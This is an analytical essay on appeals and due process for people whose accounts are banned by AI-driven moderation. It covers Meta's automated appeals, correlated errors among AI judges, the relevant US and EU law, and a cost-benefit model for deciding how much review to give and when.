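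### The Meta appeals dispute

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that in March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would let AI do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work.

Also in March, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later an automated process rejected it with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision." After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing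 worked until The New York Times intervened.

*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose accounts Meta shut down in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She paid $14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled her accounts, so we can't tell whether the ban was wrong, but we can still criticise the appeal.

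More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times raised.

Roberts is right that five mistakes by older tools reveal little about the new ones. But the 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Meta counts as a mistake and how many decisions the staff and the tools each make. If staff get 10% of decisions wrong, the new tools get 8.7% wrong. If the tools make twice as many decisions as staff, they make 74% more mistakes. Meta's figure also compares AI with people, whereas the petitioners want people to check the AI's decisions. Staff who make more mistakes than the AI could still catch many of its mistakes,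 as long as they don't make the same ones.

Meta could settle the question with an experiment that randomly assigns some appeals to AI, some to human reviewers, and some to human reviewers who see the AI's assessment. A separate panel would then investigate a sample from each group without knowing who had decided each appeal. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 8.7% from one of 10%, the panel would need to investigate about 8,000 appeals per group. Meta should report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful restorations, and publish separate results for hacked accounts and accusations of child exploitation.

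An accurate decision might not satisfy the people who appeal. Abiri argues that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept power over them, and that they also want to see that whoever holds it follows rules, gives reasons and offers a credible review. People will soon stop trusting a review that never corrects anything.

### A second AI reviewer

A company could send appeals to a second AI system built differently from the first, where the law allows it. The EU, for example, doesn't let online platforms leave complaints entirely to software. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated and both flagged the same user, that would be strong evidence against the user.

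Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that AI judges' mistakes are related. They tested ten language models as judges, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation. For ten judges and r = 0.21, the answer is about 3.5, which matches the researchers' estimate. However many judges the company adds at that correlation, they will never be worth more than 1/r, or just under five.

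Buying the second system from another company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger relationship among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, and higher correlations between models that share a developer or basic design. Using a different kind of system may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

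Shared training is one reason two models might make the same mistake. If they learned from much of the same text, both may associate detailed questions about ricin with murder, and both could wrongly flag the same toxicologist. If a company trains both on its own staff's decisions, both will also learn the staff's mistakes.

New evidence may therefore help more than a new model. The second system could read the toxicologist's explanation and a letter from the employer, which the classifier didn't have. Someone would have to check that the letter was genuine. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For appeals, the company could test the second system on 100 bans it knows were wrong. A system that upholds five of them is a useful check, but one that upholds 60 mostly repeats the first system's errors. Human reviewers need the same test,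 since Michigan's staff often accepted the same misleading wage averages that the computer used.

### What makes a review independent

An independent reviewer needs the whole record, including the conversation around the flagged message, the account's history and anything the user has sent in. A reviewer who sees only the flagged message has little reason to disagree with the classifier. The reviewer also needs the power to change the decision, which Idaho's hearing officers lacked.

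Reading appeals takes time. In Agarwaal and colleagues' study, one ad reviewer working without AI findings spent a median of 4.4 minutes per ad on the first 20 ads and 1.5 minutes on the last 20. The share of scenes that this reviewer marked wrong fell from 25% to 12%. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's appeals from the first half of 2026 would occupy about 66 full-time people. A large AI company can afford that, and software could reduce the work by granting the obvious cases.

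Reviewers should write down their own view before they see the risk score or the first decision. They should then see the classifier's finding, because it may have detected something they missed. The company can let them reconsider and keep a record of both answers. If reviewers often abandon a correct view after seeing a wrong score, the company has direct evidence of automation bias. Upholding a ban should also take reviewers as much work as lifting it.

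Finally, the company has to measure whether its reviewers reverse the right decisions. It can learn more by giving them some cases whose answers it already knows, both mistaken bans and justified ones, than by counting how often they overrule the algorithm. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the algorithm's decisions, but a reviewer could meet a target for reversals by restoring accounts at random.

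If an AI reviewer corrects more mistaken bans than the staff do, without lifting more justified ones, the company has good reason to let it decide ordinary appeals. Until then, a person should decide appeals against permanent bans. Decisions to report someone to the police should stay with people for longer, because a mistake can't be undone and there may be too few known cases to test an AI reviewer properly.

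## What does the law require of a private company that restricts access?

In the United States, an AI company can usually ban a customer without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. In the European Union, the customer may be entitled to an explanation and a human reviewer, depending on which feature they were using and how badly the ban affects them.

### Private companies and the US Constitution

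Courts apply the constitutional guarantee of due process to a private company only if its conduct counts as "state action". In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity, saying she hadn't paid. She argued that before cutting her off, it owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The Supreme Court ruled against her, although the state regulated the utility heavily and may have given it a monopoly. A banned chatbot user would have a weaker case than Jackson, because AI companies have competitors and most people need electricity more than they need a chatbot.

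A private company can, however, become a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, such as running elections, or if it acts jointly with the government. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that hosting other people's speech isn't such a function. A private nonprofit running New York's public-access television channels was therefore not a state actor when it suspended two producers, even though the city had chosen it to run them.

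Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that it is a mistake to look only to the state for protection from algorithms. It recommends codes of conduct, published impact statements and better protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could expose mistakes that only employees can see, such as Discord's failure to unlock accounts its staff had cleared. But a banned user can't enforce a code of conduct unless the company has made it a binding promise.

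### When officials put pressure on a company

The Constitution matters more if the government prompted the ban. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency for unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by coercing a private company to punish speech she disliked. To tell coercion from persuasion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

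Suppose a regulator tells an AI company to ban a journalist who criticises the government, and hints at an investigation if it refuses. Under *Vullo*, the journalist could sue the regulator. Winning damages would be harder. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo, the regulator in that case, was immune because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. The case concerned government pressure to suppress views, so it would do little to help a security tester banned for requesting attack code.

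To bring a due process claim against the company, the user would have to show that the ban was the government's decision. The test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), in which private nursing homes moved publicly funded patients to a lower level of care and the patients sought notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a state is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was in effect the state's. The patients lost because the homes had made their own medical judgements. By the same reasoning, a law requiring AI companies to watch for weapons requests probably wouldn't turn every resulting ban into state action, but a ban would probably count as state action if the government ordered the company to ban a named person.

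Users may also struggle to prove that government pressure led a company to restrict their access. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been removed sued to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove more. The Court rejected the case because they couldn't link particular removals to particular officials, and the platforms had been removing similar posts on their own. An AI user who is banned without being given a reason has even less evidence of such a link.

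### What the contract promises

Most of an American user's rights against a company that restricts access come from terms of service that the company wrote. These terms typically let the company suspend anyone it believes has broken its rules, and they often limit damages to a small sum.

A government can't protect itself this way. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that once a state has given someone a protected job or benefit, it can't write its own rules to avoid due process when taking it away. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) worries that governments will get around this ruling with side deals, such as offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software search their social media and stop their benefits without appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a deal, and that in all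 but trivial disputes with a government, people should be able to explain their case, have a human decide it, hear the reasons and appeal.

Subscribers to private services routinely accept terms that are nearly as one-sided. These terms are easier to defend because subscribers, unlike disability claimants, can go to a competitor. That defence is weaker if a few companies supply the models behind most apps, or if they share lists of banned users.

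A company that promises a procedure can be legally bound to follow it. Google promises an appeal in its new terms for Antigravity, so a user whose appeal it ignored could argue that it had broken the contract. But the user might recover only a few weeks' subscription fees, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer, and many companies' terms require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court.

### Section 230

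Even a good contract claim may fail because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under Section 230, an online service isn't liable as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable. Courts have treated removing a user's posts or closing the user's account as a publisher's decision.

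Twitter permanently banned the writer Meghan Murphy over posts about transgender women. She sued, arguing that Twitter had broken its contract and applied a new rule to her old posts. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims because they all challenged Twitter's decision not to publish what she wrote.

Section 230 was the reason users lost the six cases against platforms in Stewart's collection. In Stewart's account, people first need evidence, and then a law that gives them a claim. Better notices therefore won't help users in court if the company is immune.

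It's less clear that Section 230 protects a chatbot company that bans someone over a private conversation. The company could argue it restricted material it found objectionable. The user could reply that the company never published the prompts, so the lawsuit doesn't treat it as a publisher. Claims based on specific promises may also survive. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users pursue contract claims over Meta's alleged promise to combat fraudulent advertisements. A company that promised a human appeal and didn't provide one might face a similar claim.

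### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises human review but leaves every appeal to software may be deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A single mistaken ban would rarely meet that standard, but keeping thousands of accounts locked after clearing their owners might.

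Users can't sue under the federal act, so they depend on the commission to bring a case. State consumer laws often do let individuals sue, usually over a false statement or a financial loss. These laws are most useful to people who paid for a service and can point to something untrue the company told them.

### Credit reporting as a model

Congress has already made private companies give notice and hear disputes in one field. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dispute works roughly like this:

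1. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it, and that the person can get a free copy and dispute it.
2. The person tells the agency which entry is wrong.
3. The agency investigates, normally within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything inaccurate or that it can't verify.

The last step favours the consumer, who doesn't have to prove that the entry is false. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Terms.Law's *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025) explains that telling applicants their score was too low isn't enough. An adequate notice might say that their debt payments are high for their income and that they missed two payments recently.

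Stewart cites these laws as precedents for giving people evidence about other private decisions. They don't cover most AI bans, because the credit-reporting act excludes a company's own records of its dealings with a customer. That could change if AI companies set up a shared list of banned users. Whoever ran the list would supply reports about people to companies deciding whether to accept them, which looks much more like credit reporting.

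Credit-style disputes would work well for the facts behind a flag, such as whether a payment was missed or a login came from a new country, because a company can check them. But nobody can verify what a user intended, so a company that had to delete every unverified suspicion would have to clear nearly everyone it suspected of planning an attack. Judgements about purpose need a reviewer who can hear the user's side.

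### California and Colorado

Two states have new rules on automated decisions, and companies must follow them from January 1, 2027. Neither state's rules cover the ordinary loss of an AI account.

California approved its rules in September 2025 as part of its privacy regulations, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They apply to "significant decisions", which Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists as decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. An earlier draft also included insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services", but the agency removed them to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated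 Informative Digest* (2025). The draft's examples of essential goods were things like groceries and medicine, so a chatbot account probably wouldn't have qualified anyway.

The agency also narrowed the rules to decisions made without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so having someone click "approve" isn't enough. This is a sensible test of whether a person made the decision, but a company that passes it owes the customer none of the notices in these rules, even if its reviewer makes a mistake.

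Where the rules apply, the company must explain beforehand how it uses the technology. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the company must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. People can also ask how the system used their information and what it produced. They may need to know already that they can ask, because the agency deleted a requirement to notify people after an adverse decision.

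The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 and repealed before it took effect. The new act covers any system that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services, even if a human makes the final choice. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask the organisation to correct wrong facts, though not a score or prediction, and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

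The act's definition of human review is better than most. Reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. They must consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply accept the output by default. An AI company could adopt this definition for its own appeals, though the act doesn't require this.

The act doesn't apply to a banned chatbot user. AI services aren't on its list of covered subjects, and it also excludes content moderation and activities relating to cybersecurity or fraud-prevention technology. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

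Colorado's new AI law could still start later in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay it. The attorney general published revised draft rules in October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least another twelve months.

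Whether the law covers a restriction can depend more on what the account is used for than on which company runs it. California's definition of financial services includes transmitting money, so its rules might cover a fully automated freeze of a Google payments account like Ed Andersen's. They wouldn't cover a ban from Google's chatbot, even if the same fraud signal caused both. Colorado also covers financial services, but its exclusion for fraud prevention could defeat the claim there.

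### Federal agencies

Public bodies must follow the Constitution as well as their own rules on AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also offer the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had also told agencies to notify people after certain adverse decisions.

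The words "where appropriate" give agencies wide discretion, and senior officials can waive the requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind AI companies when they ban their own customers. But if a benefits agency used a commercial model to flag suspected fraud, the agency would owe the claimant a review, no matter who built the model.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU regulates some private bans directly through its Digital Services Act. The Act adds duties for certain types of service, so a user's rights depend on how the law classifies the service.

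A hosting service stores information at a user's request. If it suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, Article 17 requires it to give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can seek redress. Such a statement is much closer to the notice Eldridge received than to Google's message to Dunnagan.

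An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. Except for those run by small companies, platforms have two more duties. Under Article 20, they must give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The platform normally pays the fees and must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

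Chatbots don't fit these categories neatly. Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai, which Anthropic Ireland provides in the EU, fall within the act. The company's overview mentions blocking web links in search and acting against accounts, but it doesn't list the covered features. A feature that lets users publish their work to anyone is likely one of them. A private chat doesn't spread anything to the public. A user could still argue that Claude hosts the chat because it stores the history, but legislators wrote these duties mainly for social networks and marketplaces.

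This can produce odd results. Suppose one user publishes malicious code through a chatbot's public sharing feature, another asks for the same code in a private conversation, and the company bans both. The first user can probably demand reasons, a supervised complaint and an outside opinion. The second may be entitled only to reasons, or to nothing under this act, despite having exposed fewer people to the code. A company could avoid this by giving everyone it bans the fuller procedure.

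The act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. OpenAI's reviewers used a stricter internal test when they decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

### Article 22 and the two credit cases

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may help the user with the private conversation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

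A company might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one business calculating the score and another acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *SCHUFA* (2023), in which a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it described its method in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, even though the lender couldn't.

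An AI company that buys fraud scores from an outside firm could be in the lender's position. If the company nearly always bans people with high scores, the firm that calculates the scores may owe those people an explanation. The ruling also makes it harder to argue that a person made the decision if they almost always followed the score. The ruling is stricter than the American sentencing cases, where courts upheld sentences because judges had other reasons for them.

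In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) might be.

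The credit agency also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company can show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosure. This procedure resembles the proposals for an independent inspector, and it could suit a classifier whose details would help attackers. But the customer's dispute over a phone contract took years, and few people banned from a chatbot will wait that long to learn why.

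The hardest issue for a chatbot user is whether the ban affects them significantly enough. The Austrian phone contract was cheap, which suggests that the sum needn't be large, though the court wasn't asked to decide that. People who depend on an account for their work have a stronger precedent. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who can't deliver work without an AI tool might persuade a court that a ban is comparable. Someone who used the tool for recipes almost certainly wouldn't, nor would a user who had a single question sent to a weaker model.

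### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another, limited right to an explanation. They can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in an annex. These include systems for hiring, school admissions, creditworthiness, public benefits and policing. The annex doesn't include systems that decide who may use a chatbot, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

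In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to this and other digital laws. It would postpone the main duties for the listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It wouldn't postpone Article 86, but the right that article grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so delaying the classification would leave the right with little to apply to. The delay wouldn't affect a banned chatbot user, because the list doesn't cover the ban.

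The package's data protection changes could matter more. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated bans easier to justify, but users would keep the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result, which is mostly what a wrongly banned user needs.

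### One ban in three places

Suppose a freelance security tester pays $20 a month for a chatbot. A classifier mistakes authorised work for an attack, software closes the account, and the tester's appeal gets only an automatic refusal. The table shows what the tester could demand from a large AI company, assuming the ban followed a private conversation.

| Demand | Texas | California | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
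| Reasons for the ban | Only what the company has promised | Only what the company has promised | Yes, if Article 22 applies; perhaps also under the Digital Services Act |
| A copy of personal data | Yes, normally within 45 days | Yes, normally within 45 days | Yes, normally within a month |
| Correction of wrong facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review by a human | Only if promised | Only if promised | Yes, if Article 22 applies |
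| Help from a regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general or privacy agency | Data Protection Commission |
| Money | Possible claim for breach of contract or deception | Possible claim for breach of contract or deception | Possible refund, and compensation for harm caused by a GDPR breach |

In Texas, the tester's most useful right is probably the right to request data under the state's privacy act. If the company refuses the request, it must offer an appeal of the refusal, though not of the ban. A 2021 Texas law also requires the largest social media platforms to explain content removals and hear appeals, and platforms have challenged it in court. It applies to services that people use mainly to post to other users, so it wouldn't cover a private chatbot conversation.

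In California, the tester can ask the company for any inferences it has drawn to build a profile of them, and could argue that a risk score is such an inference. The company may withhold trade secrets. The new rules on automated decisions don't help, because they cover only decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, not access to a chatbot account. The tester's living may depend on the account, but restricting it isn't a decision about whether to employ the tester.

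In Ireland, the tester should request the data and human intervention in one letter, and enclose the client's contract and evidence of lost work. The contract shows that the ban was a mistake, and the lost work helps show that Article 22 applies. The company may still withhold details that would help criminals. If it doesn't respond properly, the tester can complain to the Data Protection Commission without paying for a lawyer. Even a successful complaint might lead only to a proper review, and the company could then keep the ban.

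## How much process is worth having, and when should it come?

The law mostly leaves the company to decide how many bans to review, how carefully, and whether to hear from users before or after it acts. The three factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) can help, because they essentially weigh a safeguard's benefits against its burdens. The Court wrote that the benefit of another safeguard "may be outweighed by the cost", but added that money alone doesn't settle the matter.

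### Turning the factors into a rule

The Court didn't give a formula, but we can write one. A safeguard is worth adding when the wrongful losses it prevents exceed its own cost plus the harm it lets through. For a review of bans, that means

e × s × L > c + (1 − e) × r × H,

where e is the share of bans that are wrong, s is the share of wrong bans that reviewers reverse, and L is what a wrong ban costs its victim. On the other side, c is the cost of one review, r is the share of justified bans that reviewers reverse by mistake, and H is the harm that each of those mistakes causes.

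Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, 5% of the bans are wrong, and each wrong ban costs its victim $500. Reviewing a ban costs $15. If the company reviews all of them, it reverses 80% of the wrong bans, but also 1% of the 9,500 justified ones. The review saves 400 innocent people a total of $200,000 and costs $150,000, for a net benefit of $50,000. But it also lets 95 rightly banned users back in, so it is worthwhile only if they do less than about $526 of harm each, on average. A spammer might well do less than that before the company catches the account again, but a fraudster could easily do more.

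A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose each wrongly reinstated user has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $10,000 per user, or $950,000 for all 95, which is 19 times what the review had gained. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected harm is $100 per user and the review is worthwhile again. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the result depends on the company's guess.

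At a minimum, the company should count only the extra danger created by restoring the account. Someone who can easily use a rival's model is almost as dangerous while banned as they would be with the account back. And if the company accepts new customers without checking them, it has no good reason to refuse a banned user who, after a review, seems no riskier than a new customer.

### Making review affordable

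The company could also change the review by asking the 495 people whom its reviewers want to reinstate to verify their identity, at $20 each. Suppose 85 of the 95 rightly banned users give up or get caught, and 40 of the 400 innocent people decline to hand over a passport. The review would then be worthwhile as long as each remaining offender did less than about $2,000 of harm.

That isn't enough if the expected harm is $10,000, but partial restoration might be enough. The company could return the account but keep sending biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. If this gives each innocent user back $400 of the $500 and removes 99% of the catastrophic risk, the expected harm drops to $100 per offender and the review just pays for itself.

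A third option is to review only the bans that users appeal. Suppose 200 of the wrongly banned users and 300 of the rightly banned ones appeal.

| Type of review | Losses prevented | Cost of checks | Offenders reinstated | Break-even harm per offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ban | $200,000 | $150,000 | 95 | $526 |
| Every ban, with identity checks | $180,000 | $159,900 | 10 | $2,010 |
| Every ban, with partial restoration | $160,000 | $150,000 | 95 | $105 |
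| Appealed bans only | $80,000 | $7,500 | 3 | $24,167 |

Waiting for appeals is by far the best value, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. It is worthwhile even if each offender does $10,000 of expected harm. But it leaves 340 innocent people banned, compared with 100 when the company reviews every ban. Somebody planning an attack may also write a better appeal than the average spammer, so the error rate could be higher than 1% in the cases that matter most.

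The $500 is an average, and some people will lose far more. The majority in *Mathews* reasoned that a disabled worker would probably need the money less than someone on welfare. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative and noted that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family reportedly lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, leaving him, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. A company can't investigate everybody's finances, but it can let users say that a ban threatens their job and review those cases first.

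### When the hearing should come first

If users keep their accounts until the review is over, innocent people lose nothing while they wait. But users who deserve a ban keep their access too, so nearly all of them will ask for a review, and reviewing only appeals no longer saves work. A hearing before the ban therefore takes a lot of work, and it makes most sense when a later hearing can't repair the damage.

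The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) shows how much the timing of a hearing can matter. New York City already gave welfare recipients more warning than most banned AI users get. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and submit a written statement. A full hearing was available only after the payments stopped. The Court held that recipients must be able to speak to the decision-maker and question witnesses before losing their payments. It reasoned that people without money for food are in immediate trouble, and that searching for food leaves them less able to fight the welfare office. The early hearing could be fairly simple because a complete one would follow.

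Eldridge would have received all his back payments if he had won, so in his case the Court counted only the hardship of waiting. An AI company can refund a $20 subscription, but it can't restore a client that a freelance programmer lost during the ban. The dissenting justices in *Mackey v. Montrym*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about suspended driving licences, would have required an earlier hearing when the facts were in dispute, delay would not damage any valid public interest, and winning later couldn't make up for the whole loss. Their argument lost, but it gives companies a useful test. A ban on a freelancer for supposedly signing up from the wrong country could easily meet all three conditions, and the company could safely wait a week for a reply before imposing the ban.

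### When the company may act first

Waiting for a hearing before acting is sometimes dangerous. Even the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goss v. Lopez*, which gave suspended pupils a right to be heard, allows a school to remove a dangerous pupil immediately if notice and a hearing follow "as soon as practicable". Two later cases help show how soon that is.

In June 1976, a urine test found a drug in a racehorse trained by John Barchi in New York. State rules presumed that the trainer had either given the horse the drug or failed to guard it. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his licence for 15 days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the public had an interest in honest racing and an expert's test result was enough for a temporary suspension, even though nobody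 had challenged it yet. But Barchi was entitled to a hearing and a decision "without appreciable delay" after the suspension began. New York had no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so he would probably have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

The second case concerned the president of a small bank in Iowa. A grand jury charged him with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, and the FDIC suspended him. He could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision up to 60 days later. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The justices considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed it, and how likely the suspension was to be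 a mistake. They gave the most weight to the grand jury's charges, because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe that he had committed a crime. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Court similarly held that an arrest and criminal charges had served the purpose of a hearing before a suspension without pay.

A classifier's flag provides much less assurance than a grand jury indictment or even a positive urine test. Nobody independent has looked at the case, because the company trained the classifier, chose the threshold and imposed the ban. When the harm is rare, most flags are also false. A company that acts on a flag alone should therefore finish its review within days, not the 90 days the banker might have waited.

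Barchi's case also shows that a short suspension can end before anyone reviews it. OpenAI lets developers ask to end a seven-day suspension early, but a reply on the eighth day would be useless. For ChatGPT's 24-hour lockouts, even a quick human review may come too late. Warning users beforehand would help more, as would checking each lockout before counting it towards a longer suspension or a ban.

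The justices in the banker's case pointed out that a suspended person also has an interest in avoiding a rushed decision, because an official who is still in doubt will probably leave the suspension in place. A company could address this by restoring access automatically if it misses its own deadline, at least where the suspected harm is minor. For suspected attack planning, it could restore only the less dangerous features until the reviewer finishes.

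### Matching the process to the restriction

Martin and colleagues criticise rules that require the same safeguards for every important use of AI. They argue that under *Mathews*, more risk calls for more process, and that unnecessary process can hurt the people it is supposed to help. American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the Covid-19 pandemic, but less than 60% when applications surged. If many people opted out of software that only checks forms for blank answers, an agency would have to run two systems, and everyone could wait longer. Similarly, an AI company that had its staff review every refused request would have fewer people to review bans.

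One reasonable way to divide up the effort would be:

| Restriction | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request or weaker model | Nothing for the individual user | A notice, a feedback button and regular checks on a sample of refusals |
| Extra checks on an account | A notice that names the subject of concern | An end date and a way to explain the work |
| Suspension of up to a week | A warning, if it is safe to give one | A review within a day or two |
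| Permanent ban | Reasons and a week to reply, or an immediate suspension if waiting is dangerous | An appeal to a different reviewer, with a deadline |
| Report to the police | Approval from a second trained reviewer | Notice to the user once it is safe, and a correction to the police if the report was wrong |

The arithmetic supports the top row: if a mistaken refusal costs a user 50 cents, a $15 review isn't worthwhile even if every refusal is wrong. But the software could ask "What do you need this for?" at almost no cost. Users could lie, so this works best when the company can check the answer or when believing a lie would do little harm.

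For police reports, nearly all the protection has to come before the report is sent. Suppose a mistaken report does $50,000 of harm to the person, and a second reviewer costs $200 per case. If that reviewer stops one mistaken report in every 100 cases, the review prevents an average of $500 of harm per case. But the reviewer might also stop a report that would have prevented a shooting. The second review should therefore take hours at most, and the reviewer should have to write down why the danger isn't real before stopping a report.

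### What the arithmetic leaves out

Under the formula, the company should abolish reviews if they never caught a mistake. Mashaw's complaint that the Court neglected values applies here too. The majority in *Goldberg* took a broader view, and connected uninterrupted welfare with the country's commitment to people's "dignity and well-being". Adding a term for dignity to the formula, perhaps $10 for each person who gets a hearing, would let anybody pick the figure that gave the answer they wanted.

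I think anyone who permanently loses an account should at least get reasons and a chance to reply, regardless of the formula's result. Providing these takes little work for a company that already has records of what the user did. The company can then use the formula to decide whether to add anything that takes more work, such as an interview or a second reviewer.

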